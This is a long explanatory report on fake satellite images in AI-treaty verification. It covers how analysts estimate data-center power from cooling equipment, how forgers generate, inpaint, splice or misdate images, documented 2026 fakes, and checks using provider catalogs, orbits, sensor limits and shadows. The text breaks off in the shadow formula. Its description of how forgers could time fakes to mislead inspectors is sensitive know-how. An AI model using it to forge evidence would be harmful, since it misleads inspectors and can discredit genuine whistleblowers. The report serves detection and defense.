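# Fabricated satellite images of data centers and how inspectors can check them independently

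## What satellite images show of a data center, and why an inspector is handed one

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that run around the clock, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much AI computing power a country may build up without supervision. Any such agreement would need inspectors to check compliance. Countries would declare their large data centers, and inspectors would monitor them. A country could cheat by building another data center and not declaring it.

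Suppose an insider, perhaps an electrician who worked there, reports such a building to the inspectorate and includes a satellite image. This submitted image gives inspectors a roof, rows of cooling machines and a location to investigate. But generative AI models can produce convincing overhead pictures of buildings that do not exist, and fake satellite images already circulate, so inspectors have to test the image before they act on it. They can examine the file itself, and they can get an independent image, meaning one of the same place that the inspectorate obtains through a channel the insider does not control.

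### Satellites and insiders in the proposed agreements

These agreements are so far only proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that the field uses as a unit of computing power; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

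Actual diplomacy is far behind the draft, and the recent steps by the US and China neither limit data centers nor send anyone to inspect them. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

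The proposals usually include both satellites and whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a violation and classes both remote sensing and whistleblowers as "national technical means", methods a state can use without the suspect's consent. Some arms control treaties already forbid parties to interfere with that kind of monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, and the five that include protections for whistleblowers are all among them.

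Researchers disagree about how much weight to give satellite images and whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programs among six main layers of verification, any of which could in principle be enough on its own if states implemented it fully. They treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state could put its computers underground or underwater. But they add that hiding a building from satellites takes specialist contractors and extra staff, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also rate whistleblower programs highly, but would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for buildings, since a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)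 proposes secure and, if necessary, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about satellites, at least for big sites. They find that data centers above roughly 10 megawatts (MW) have cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings of their size, which makes satellites a good first filter. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open analysis. In the most recent survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

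So an inspectorate should expect to receive images from insiders, and should expect some to be false. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting sanctions. Those who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Payments that large would tempt both honest witnesses and swindlers. Anonymity protects a frightened employee, but it also stops inspectors from asking who the source is and whether the source ever worked at the site. A government could also send a fake insider to embarrass a rival or to get inspectors into one of the rival's military compounds.

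### Kinds of satellite image

An optical image records reflected sunlight, in color or in black and white, and looks like a photograph from above. It needs daylight and a clear sky. To make a radar image, the satellite sends down microwave pulses and records their echoes, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. This works at night and through cloud, but reading the images takes training. A thermal image records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which an analyst can use to estimate their temperature. Thermal images are appealing here because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat.

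How much detail an image shows depends mainly on its pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Sentinel-2, a European public program, supplies free optical images with 10 m pixels. The best commercial optical satellites reach about 0.3 m, so one Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as about 1,100 of theirs. Thermal images are coarser. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of around 100 m, and even HotSat-2, an unusually sharp thermal satellite that the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, reaches only 3.5 m.

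Revisit time is the interval before a satellite system can photograph the same place again. A pair of Sentinel-2 satellites passes over any point on the equator every five days, and over higher latitudes more often, and photographs nearly all land on the way without needing a request. Commercial satellites with 0.3 m pixels see a strip only ten to twenty kilometers wide, but they can tilt to reach a target off to the side. An operator with several of them can usually photograph a given spot about once a day, weather permitting, though it does so only if it has a reason to.

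That reason is often that a customer has tasked the satellite, which means ordering it to photograph a chosen place in a chosen period. An archive image is one that a provider (the company or public program that runs the satellites and supplies their images) collected and stored before anyone asked for it. For most of the Earth's surface, the archives hold frequent coarse images but only occasional sharp ones, taken at irregular intervals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide to reading such pictures, gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and of hundreds to several thousand dollars for a recent sharp image. Buying several images quickly becomes expensive for a private researcher, but a treaty body checking a serious accusation can easily afford them.

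### What shows from above

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, many of which it finds and measures using satellite images. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment outside the building, backup generators, and a substation. The building itself is a poor clue because many other buildings also have a big footprint and a flat, often pale roof. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a building with trucks and loading bays along its edges and little else is probably a warehouse.

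Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data center, because the chips produce so much heat that the equipment needed to remove it extends around the hall or onto the roof. The two common types are air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Chillers are long boxes with a grid of small fans on top, set in neat rows. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, stand in rectangular clusters and have a few very large fans; at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each fan is 5.5 m across. Backup generators, usually diesel, look like narrow containers lined up beside the hall, with no fans. An American substation appears as a gray slab with transformers and thin steel frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation is often inside its own building, so an inspector can conclude less from not seeing one.

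Pixel size determines how much of this an analyst can use. The Federation estimates that most of these features require pixels of 0.5 m or smaller, and the fans on an air-cooled chiller become distinct only below about 0.3 m. With 10 m pixels, individual machines are not visible, but land clearing and new roofs are. A large data center also takes long enough to build that even coarse images can capture it in stages. The ground is cleared, foundations go in, a steel frame goes up, a roof covers it, and the cooling equipment and substation arrive near the end. A project typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

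Two cases in the Federation's guide show how this is useful in practice. In April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in late August, though the guide acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the other case, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Pictures taken from a hired airplane in April 2025 showed 35. Turbines can also be counted in a sharp satellite image, and one from October 2025 showed 12. Comparing the number of machines with the number permitted is close to what an inspectorate would do under an AI agreement.

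### From cooling equipment to megawatts

A count of chillers is of limited use on its own, but Epoch AI's method uses four steps to convert it into a quantity that an agreement might limit.

An analyst begins by identifying the type of cooling and then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the diameter of the fans and the ground each unit takes up. Next comes an estimate of how much heat one unit can remove. For this Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relation between visible features and capacity, with separate models for chillers and for cooling towers. The third step gives the power of the computing equipment, or IT power:

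IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is there because the chillers also carry off heat from power supplies and lighting, so their total capacity is somewhat larger than what the computers alone draw. The last step goes the other way and adds everything the site consumes besides computing:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another figure.

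The Omaha site illustrates the second step. One building there has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model uses this to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions (3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton).

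Estimates usually agree less closely than that. Specifications suggest that a given unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. Where it had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expectation of 300 MW.

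The larger danger is mistaking one type of cooling machine for another. Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the machines were air-cooled condensers. Some sites also have nothing to count. The standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

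### What stays out of sight

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a data center or what they are computing, because optical, radar and thermal sensors observe only the outside of a closed building. Images taken during construction come closest, since the exposed foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the builders have planned for. Even whether the site is running is hard to tell from an optical image. An analyst can count the fans but cannot see how fast they turn, and cars in the parking lot show only that some staff have come to work.

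Epoch AI also estimates the number of chips from a site's power, but this requires information that isn't in the image. It looks up who owns the site, works out which chips that company was buying at the time, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. If the site is undeclared, its owner may be unknown or lying, which leaves no reliable figure for the power per chip. The building may also hold no AI chips at all. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that more than 80% of the electricity used in data centers went to work other than AI. Cryptocurrency mines run on a similar scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW and some as large as 500 MW each.

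An inspectorate may therefore be able to learn from a genuine image where a building stands, how large it is, and roughly how many megawatts its equipment can cool. To find out whether the building breaks an agreement on AI, the inspectorate needs people who can go inside, or other evidence.

### An invented case

The following case is fictitious, with round numbers.

In October an inspectorate receives an allegation from an insider, with one optical image attached. Its pixels are 0.3 m wide on the ground. The insider says a satellite took it on 14 March of the same year at 10:30 solar time (the time a sundial would show), over a site at latitude 40° north. The image shows a hall 250 m long, 100 m wide and 15 m high, 80 chillers measuring 12 by 2.4 m each, and a substation measuring 150 by 100 m. The insider says this is an undeclared data center with a total facility power of 100 MW, and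 construction began 18 months before the image, in September of the year before last.

The parts of the story fit together plausibly. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a 100 MW facility has about 71 MW of IT power. The cooling capacity should lie between those two figures, so each of the 80 chillers would have to remove between 0.9 and 1.25 MW of heat, or roughly 250 to 355 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts). Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers as long horizontal boxes rated at a few hundred tons each, so this is plausible. An analyst who arrived at 71 MW by Epoch AI's method would still have to allow for anything from about 51 to 100 MW. The 18-month timeline is also plausible, though it is at the short end of the usual range for a finished site.

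The allegation would be serious if true. The hall could hold about 70,000 H100s, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 1 MW per thousand. That is more than four thousand times the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored.

But a story that hangs together is weak evidence, because everything needed to make it do so is public. A forger can read Epoch AI's formulas as easily as an inspector can, and draw the right number of chillers. Inspectors need facts that the forger could not arrange, and how much they can get from a second image depends on its pixels:

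| Image | Pixel size | Hall, in pixels | One chiller, in pixels | Substation, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | 0.3 m | 833 × 333 | 40 × 8 | 500 × 333 |
| HotSat-2 thermal | 3.5 m | 71 × 29 | 3.4 × 0.7 | 43 × 29 |
| Sentinel-2 optical | 10 m | 25 × 10 | 1.2 × 0.2 | 15 × 10 |

An inspector can count the chillers only in the sharp commercial image, and even there a fan less than a meter across covers only about three pixels. The thermal image could show a warm row of chillers but not each machine. In the free Sentinel-2 image, the chillers blend into the ground, but the hall fills about 250 pixels, enough to show whether anything that size stands there.

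## How fake satellite images are made and where they have appeared

Someone who wants to deceive inspectors with a satellite image has four main options. They can generate the whole scene with an AI model, add an AI-generated building to a real image, paste in a piece copied from somewhere else, or give a real, unaltered image a false location or date. Inspectors need to know what each method leaves unchanged, because they can start their checks there.

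### Four kinds of fabrication

In a wholly generated scene, a model generates every pixel, usually from a written description. The forger can ask for any building, but the model also has to invent the surroundings, such as the access road, the field boundaries and the neighboring farms. If the allegation includes coordinates, those details will be wrong for that spot, and even an old, coarse image of it may be enough to show this. The method therefore suits a forger who keeps the location vague or picks a featureless one, such as open desert. A fake of this kind was probably behind a story that spread in March 2026, which claimed that American jets had bombed aircraft Iran had painted on the ground. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that the picture came from Google's AI tools. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war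 disinformation*, a report for the news agency AFP, describes an image with much the same story that had gibberish in place of coordinates.

Painting a generated object into a genuine image, called inpainting, is more dangerous to an inspectorate. The forger marks an area, and the model fills it with something new that blends into the rest. Everything outside the area is genuine, so the roads and fields match any map. In the invented case, the forger would start from a genuine image of farmland at 40° north and have a model add the hall, the 80 chillers and the substation. But the surroundings would still show the crops, vehicles and shadows from the day the satellite recorded them.

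*GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real and fake overhead images for testing detection software, distinguishes two versions of inpainting. In one, the forger keeps the model's whole output, so the model generated even the pixels that look unchanged. In the other, the forger cuts the new object out of the output and pastes it into the original image. An inspector who finds the original can then subtract one image from the other. If nobody has resized or recompressed the file, the difference is zero everywhere except where the forger pasted the object.

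A forger can fake an image without AI by copying a piece from another image (splicing) or from elsewhere in the same one (copy-move), then softening the edges. For a fake data center, the obvious source is an image of a real one. The copied chillers would be correct down to the fans, which a generative model can't guarantee, but they would keep the shadows and viewing angle of the source image. An inspector could also look for the same roof among known sites, such as those in Epoch AI's public database.

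Many copied patches are meant to hide something. On Yandex Maps, a Russian mapping service, squares of repeated trees covered a military facility near St Petersburg until the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported it in August 2026. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, calls it a poor effort because the repetition was conspicuous and other providers' images showed the buildings underneath. He adds that an edit made with generative AI could have been harder to spot. An older case should worry an inspectorate more, because it shows that an image bought for comparison could itself be false. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Matt Korda, who writes about nuclear forces for the Federation, warns in its *Google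 Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a government could ask providers under its influence to adjust an image until nothing in it looks suspicious.

The last option is to attach a false date or place to a genuine image. Software that looks for signs of editing will find none, because nobody has edited the image. In the invented case, the submitted image could show a lawful, declared data center in another country, or the right building in the wrong year. But the shadows still fit the true date and latitude, and the building still stands at its true address, where other satellites have photographed it.

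Forgers can combine these methods and also fake the supplier. In January 2026, someone set up an X account in the name of MizarVision, a real satellite intelligence company in Shanghai, with stolen logos. During the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began at the end of February, one of the fake account's posts showed smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) points out that the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, a sign of copying, and that the oil tanks below them were real. MizarVision had already warned that it had no account on X. A provider's logo on a submitted image is therefore very weak evidence of its source until the provider confirms the sale.

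### From redrawn cities to invented power plants

In 2021, Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and four colleagues drew attention to the problem by making fake satellite images of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's reprint of the university's own account, describes their method. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the system on maps of one city and satellite images of the same streets until it could turn the map into a plausible image, then gave it a map of Tacoma. After training on Seattle, it produced a neighborhood with low buildings and greenery. The version based on Beijing had taller buildings and dark shadows. In both, the roads and buildings stayed roughly where they are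 in reality.

That last feature helps a forger because the fake agrees with a street map, but it also limits the forger, who needs a map to start from. To learn how to detect such images, Zhao's team looked for statistical differences in color and fine texture that an untrained viewer would miss.

Diffusion models have since largely replaced adversarial networks. During training, software adds noise to real images step by step, and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce an image that matches a text description. Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) studied this use of diffusion models with arms control in mind in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a model anyone can download, using 202 satellite images of 185 nuclear power plants. They trained a separate version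 only on variations of one image of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany, and could then prompt it to show the plant in winter, at another time of day or in a desert.

The test with human judges used more ordinary overhead scenes from the United States. Four people looked at 836 images, each judging a share of them. They took 57% of the best method's fakes for real, but only 75% of the genuine images. People who know that some images are fake will also reject real ones. For an inspectorate, that error deserves as much attention as accepting fakes, because it means ignoring real evidence.

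A larger study followed in September 2024, this time with fake images of nuclear plants. In Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues' *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024), 447 members of the public recruited online rated how realistic each image looked, from 1 to 5. Genuine images averaged 3.75 and the best fakes 3.50, though a trained analyst would presumably do better at telling them apart. Another group of participants saw four images at a time, all from the same model, and rated how much they looked like the same facility. The best method averaged only 2.9 out of 5, which suggests the models struggled to depict the same plant consistently.

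In a companion project, *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024), researchers in Berlin and Princeton got around this by building a three-dimensional model of a plant in a game engine, the software used to render video games. They could then view the plant from any angle, at any hour and under any cloud cover, and pass each view to an image model that made it look realistic. They wanted practice material for exercises in which people play inspectors. They acknowledged that the streets were too simple, the buildings lopsided and the shadows sometimes inconsistent. They had not yet produced radar or infrared images, or a series of images timed to match a real satellite's passes.

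Those flaws are poor protection today. The September study used version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, while Arndt and colleagues now use much newer generators, including version 3.5 and Flux 2, so the ratings from 2024 understate what a forger can do. Some of the newer models are made for overhead images and give the user more control than a text prompt does. Several take a map as a template. Others accept acquisition metadata, which lets a forger specify where and when a satellite supposedly took the image and at what pixel size.

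### The Google Earth tool

All of this took some technical skill until 30 July 2026, when Google added an image generator called Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, its free online globe. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested using it to picture Pompeii rebuilt or an empty lot in Tokyo as a shopping district. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool started from the user's current map view, and the user described changes and refined the result with further requests. A forger could therefore get a genuine image of the right place with one click.

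Researchers and journalists began testing it at once. Henk van Ess, an investigator who works from public sources, told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026) that he had asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other things, and that the tool refused none of his requests. NPR made pictures of fires on Kharg Island, where Iran has a major oil terminal. Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026) reports that users also created false military installations at real locations. The test closest to an undeclared data center may be one by the news site 404 Media, quoted by FlowingData, in which reporters added skyscrapers to a rural area.

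For his own test, Korda had the tool draw a Russian intercontinental missile silo, the kind of object treaty inspectors look for, beside a real one. He published the picture and challenged readers to identify the real silo, which is on the right. He didn't measure how many specialists the picture would fool, so it is only a demonstration. A data center should be easier to fake than a silo because it is a flat roof with rows of boxes. The harder part is matching the number and size of the boxes to the claimed power, but a forger can correct a mismatch by asking the tool again.

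Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, about a day after releasing it, and said it was working on stronger safeguards. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes the company's defense that the generated images carried watermarks and never appeared to other users of Google Earth. According to Google's instructions, the tool also did not support direct downloads. But users could still take screenshots, and Google mentioned people sharing them in its withdrawal statement.

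The invisible watermark, SynthID, is more useful to inspectors than the rest. If Google's detector finds it in a submitted image, Google's AI almost certainly made or altered at least part of that image. Inspectors learn little from a negative result, because a forger can choose a model that adds no watermark. The availability of other models also means that the tool's withdrawal did little to hinder determined forgers. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the tool had only streamlined a process people were already using, and he cited a fake from the start of the Iran war as an example.

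### The *Tehran Times* image

That fake became the best-documented case of its kind. In early March 2026, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language daily close to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X, labeled as before and after an Iranian drone strike, and said they showed that an American radar in Qatar had been destroyed. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the post, and Chopra puts the picture's total views across social media in the millions.

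Fact-checkers matched the "before" image to one in Google Earth dated 10 February 2025. It shows an American naval base in Manama, Bahrain, which is not the country claimed. They also found a row of parked cars in identical positions in both pictures, although the "after" image was supposed to show the site more than a year later, following an attack. Whoever made the "after" image had evidently started from the "before" image.

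Schenk (2026), in the Lead Stories article *Fact Check*, examined what appears to be the same pair of images, which a Facebook user had posted on 28 February without a description. He laid one image over the other and switched between them. The second image showed two extra structures on top of a nearly flat-roofed building, which an explosion would not add, and other buildings had changed shape and had different solar panels. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, ran the picture through Google's detector, which found the SynthID watermark. If the Facebook pair is the same one, the picture was already circulating before the newspaper posted it as Qatar, and different people may have faked the damage and given the false location.

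Only the watermark test needed special software. The other tests depended on finding the original, which was easy because the forger had used an image that anyone can look up. A more careful forger would buy an unpublished archive image and alter it. Inspectors would then have to search the providers' catalogs for the original, and might not find it.

The newspaper's story was also closer to the truth than its picture. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show damage there, including to a white dome that appears in the fake, though the details differ. Summers adds that, according to Al Jazeera, two missiles had also hit Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, describes another fake picture of the supposedly wrecked radar, posted on 3 March, that looks nothing like the actual installation. Someone who checked only whether these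 pictures were fake could have concluded that the bases were unharmed.

### Why someone might plant a fake on an inspectorate

The makers of these fakes wanted to mislead the public or hide a site from people browsing a map. None of the cases involves an image used to deceive arms inspectors, so what follows is reasoning about who would gain from deceiving them.

The simplest motive for faking an image is to get inspectors into a rival's military site. A state could add a data center to a genuine image of the site and have a supposed insider pass it to the inspectors. This works only if they go in before getting a new image, which would show that the building isn't there. The allegation is therefore likely to come with a reason to hurry, such as a warning that the owners will move the chips within days. Real insiders have reasons to hurry too, so urgency doesn't show whether the image is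 fake, but it is a poor reason to go in without checking a new one.

A state with a real undeclared data center might send the inspectorate fake images of other sites to keep it busy. The number of fakes would matter more than their quality, because each would only have to pass a first look. Hoster and colleagues needed several minutes of work per image in 2024, while checking each one could require a new sharp image and analysts' time. An inspectorate can defend itself by starting with the checks that take the least effort and by recording which channels false images have come through before.

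A fake image would do the most damage if it were used to discredit a true allegation. Suppose a government learns that an electrician has reported its hidden data center. It might slip a fake image in with the electrician's evidence, or invent a second witness who sends in the same story with a fake attached. When the inspectors expose the fake, the government announces that the whole affair was fabricated, and the electrician looks like a liar. Governments can also dismiss genuine images as fakes without planting one, though a planted fake would give them evidence to cite. Godin expects them to dismiss genuine satellite images this way more often now, and Korda makes the same point about officials faced with evidence they dislike.

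Some false images may come from people who mean the inspectorate no harm. An honest employee who has no photograph might attach one found online, or have an AI model draw the site, without realizing how much this damages the credibility of a true account.

### What the forger would have to match

A forger can now easily make a single convincing image. But the building in the image submitted in the invented case supposedly took 18 months to put up, and a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites would have passed over the site at least 110 times in that period. Clouds would spoil many of the pictures, but the clear ones should show the building going up in stages. These pictures are in a public archive that the forger doesn't control and that other people may already have copied.

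The inspectors could also ask the insider for another picture, perhaps of the steel frame the previous autumn. A forger would then have to show the same hall at an earlier stage, from a different angle and with the sun in a different position, which the models in the 2024 study did badly. The forger could solve this with a three-dimensional model like the one Hoster and colleagues built, but that would take more work. The forger would still have no control over images that other people hold or that a satellite will take next week.

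A forger can avoid most of this by choosing a real building, such as a warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine, and lying only about what goes on inside. Every archive will then show the building. But the forger can no longer invent the evidence, and the story has to fit the cooling equipment already on the site, the year the roof went on and the heat the building gives off.

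## Checking the submitted file: provider record, orbit, shadows and automatic detectors

Inspectors can test much of an insider's story before paying for a new image. A genuine satellite image comes from a particular satellite, which had to be within sight of the place at the claimed time, and anyone can compute how high the sun stood then. These checks take free data, some trigonometry and a few hours of an analyst's time. An automatic detector can classify an image as real or fake from its pixels within seconds, but inspectors need much longer to decide how far to trust the result, so it makes sense to run the detector last.

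### The provider's scene record

Inspectors should first ask the insider which satellite took the image. Providers keep searchable catalogs of their satellites' images. Each image has a scene record, which gives the satellite, the time, the footprint (the outline of the ground covered), the viewing angle and an identifier. The American provider Vantor includes a full example in its catalog documentation, which still carries the company's former name, Maxar. The satellite WorldView-1 took the example image over Antarctica on 9 February 2011 at 13:11:08 UTC, looking 32.9° away from straight down. The sun was 22.5° above the horizon, and clouds covered 99% of the scene.

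If an insider has the identifier, inspectors can save time, because Maxar's *STAC Item Example* explains that each identifier belongs to only one Vantor satellite image. Otherwise, inspectors can search by place and date. Other providers' catalogs work in much the same way. Planet's *SkySatCollect* lists nearly the same fields for the company's optical images, and Umbra's *Archive Catalog Searching via STAC API* describes similar searches for radar images.

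In the invented case, the insider gave a date, time and place but did not name the satellite. Few commercial satellites take images with 0.3 m pixels, so inspectors would only have to search a handful of catalogs for images of those coordinates taken on 14 March.

A matching record in a provider's catalog would show that a satellite photographed the place when the insider says it did. The submitted file could still be an altered copy, because a forger can start from a genuine image and cite its record. Finding no record is harder to interpret. If the insider named a satellite and its provider has no such image, the insider is wrong about something important. If the insider doesn't know which satellite took the image, perhaps because a colleague passed it on, the search may have missed the right catalog. Governments don't publicly list their spy satellites' images, and commercial providers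 sometimes withhold theirs.

### Where the satellite was

The inspector next checks whether the satellite could have photographed the site. The US Space Force tracks satellites and publishes their orbital elements, the numbers that a standard free program called SGP4 uses to compute a satellite's position at a given time. The inspector takes the elements published closest to the claimed time, computes the position, and works out the angle at which the satellite would have had to point. If the site was beyond the horizon, or further to the side than the satellite can tilt, the satellite did not take the picture at that time. Luke Fischer, co-founder of the image marketplace SkyFi, recommends this check in the SpaceNews article *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (Werner, 2026).

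Public elements are accurate enough for the purpose. Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, computed the positions of 501 Starlink communications satellites in April 2026 and compared them with elements published later. The median error was about 1 km after six hours and 38 km after a week. A satellite at their height covers 38 km in about five seconds, so using week-old elements would rarely change the answer. For an image from months ago, inspectors can use elements from the right day, because the Space-Track website keeps old ones. Jankovic also tried a much more detailed model of the forces on each satellite, but its median error over a week was twice as large, so inspectors don't need more elaborate software.

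In April 2026 CelesTrak's *NORAD GP Element Sets* warned that five-digit catalog numbers would run out around 20 July, and that satellites cataloged after that would not appear in the traditional two-line format. Inspectors whose software reads only that format could miss the newest imaging satellites and wrongly conclude that no satellite was overhead.

Checking the orbit would catch about seven in ten forgers who named WorldView-1 and picked a date at random. The satellite flies at about 496 km and, by tilting up to 30°, can see ground about 290 km to either side of its track. At latitude 40°, this gives it a daytime view of any one spot on roughly three days in ten. The check would not catch a forger who ran the same free program first to choose a date. Passing it also doesn't prove that the satellite photographed the site, because it may have been photographing something else.

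The time of day is a stricter test for most optical satellites, because their orbits bring them over each latitude at nearly the same solar time every day. However, an inspector could misapply the test by using an outdated crossing time. For WorldView-1, the European Space Agency's (ESA) *About WorldView-1* gives 10:30, which would closely fit the image in the invented case, while ESA's *WorldView-1 Objectives* gives 13:30. The pages differ because the operator moved the satellite to a 13:30 crossing in 2016, according to *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database. If the insider named WorldView-1, the claim would be about three hours off, but an inspector relying on the first page would accept it. The inspector can avoid this error by using orbital elements from the date in question.

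The orbit check can work on a photograph of a print. In August 2019, President Trump tweeted a photograph of a printed image, with a black block over one corner, that showed the damage after a failed rocket launch in Iran. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, identified its source in SatTrackCam's *Image from Trump tweet identified as imagery by USA 224* (2019). The round launch platform looked like an ellipse, and from its proportions he calculated that the camera had been about 46° above the horizon as seen from the site. USA 224, a classified American satellite whose orbit amateurs follow, was at that angle at 09:44:21 UTC. Langbroek then measured the direction of a mast's shadow, which gave a time of 09:46:25, about two minutes later and within his margin of error.

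Melissa Hanham, an imagery specialist, had not believed that a satellite could take such a sharp picture, but she told Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) that the satellite's position made it very likely that one had. One of Langbroek's readers pointed out that a tilted phone would also distort the circle. Another replied that the text boxes on the print should be rectangular, so their shape would reveal any tilt and allow a correction. An inspector who receives a phone picture of a computer screen could use the edges of the screen to correct it in the same way.

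### What the sensor can record

An image may also have properties that the named satellite cannot produce. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, an account on X posted a color image of a ship burning at the Konarak naval base. It closely resembled a WorldView-1 image that Vantor had released earlier that day, but WorldView-1 records only black and white. "They ran it through an AI program and colorized it," Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews. SpaceNews attributes the post to the Chinese company MizarVision, but the poster's identity is uncertain because an impostor was using MizarVision's name on X at the time.

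Someone who knew only that the image came from WorldView-1 could have spotted the problem without seeing Vantor's original. But the test shows only that the image was altered. The ship was the subject of Vantor's original image, so an inspector who rejected the colored copy as a fake would also have dismissed a real event.

Pixel size provides a similar check. *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center, lists WorldView-1's resolution as 0.5 m, so the satellite could not have taken the image in the invented case, which has 0.3 m pixels. Resolution also worsens as a satellite tilts. In the Antarctic image, taken at 32.9°, each pixel covers about 0.71 m. A file that combines a large tilt with the satellite's best pixel size therefore needs explaining.

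Some mismatches have innocent explanations. Software can resize an image to any pixel size, although this adds no real detail. Many satellites record a sharp black-and-white image and a coarser color one, and providers routinely merge the two. An analyst can also take the colors from a different satellite's image. When an image fails this test, inspectors should ask who processed it before they call it a forgery.

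### Shadows

Shadows allow inspectors to check the date and time without knowing which satellite took the image. On level ground:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(sun's elevation)

The elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. It follows from the place and time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

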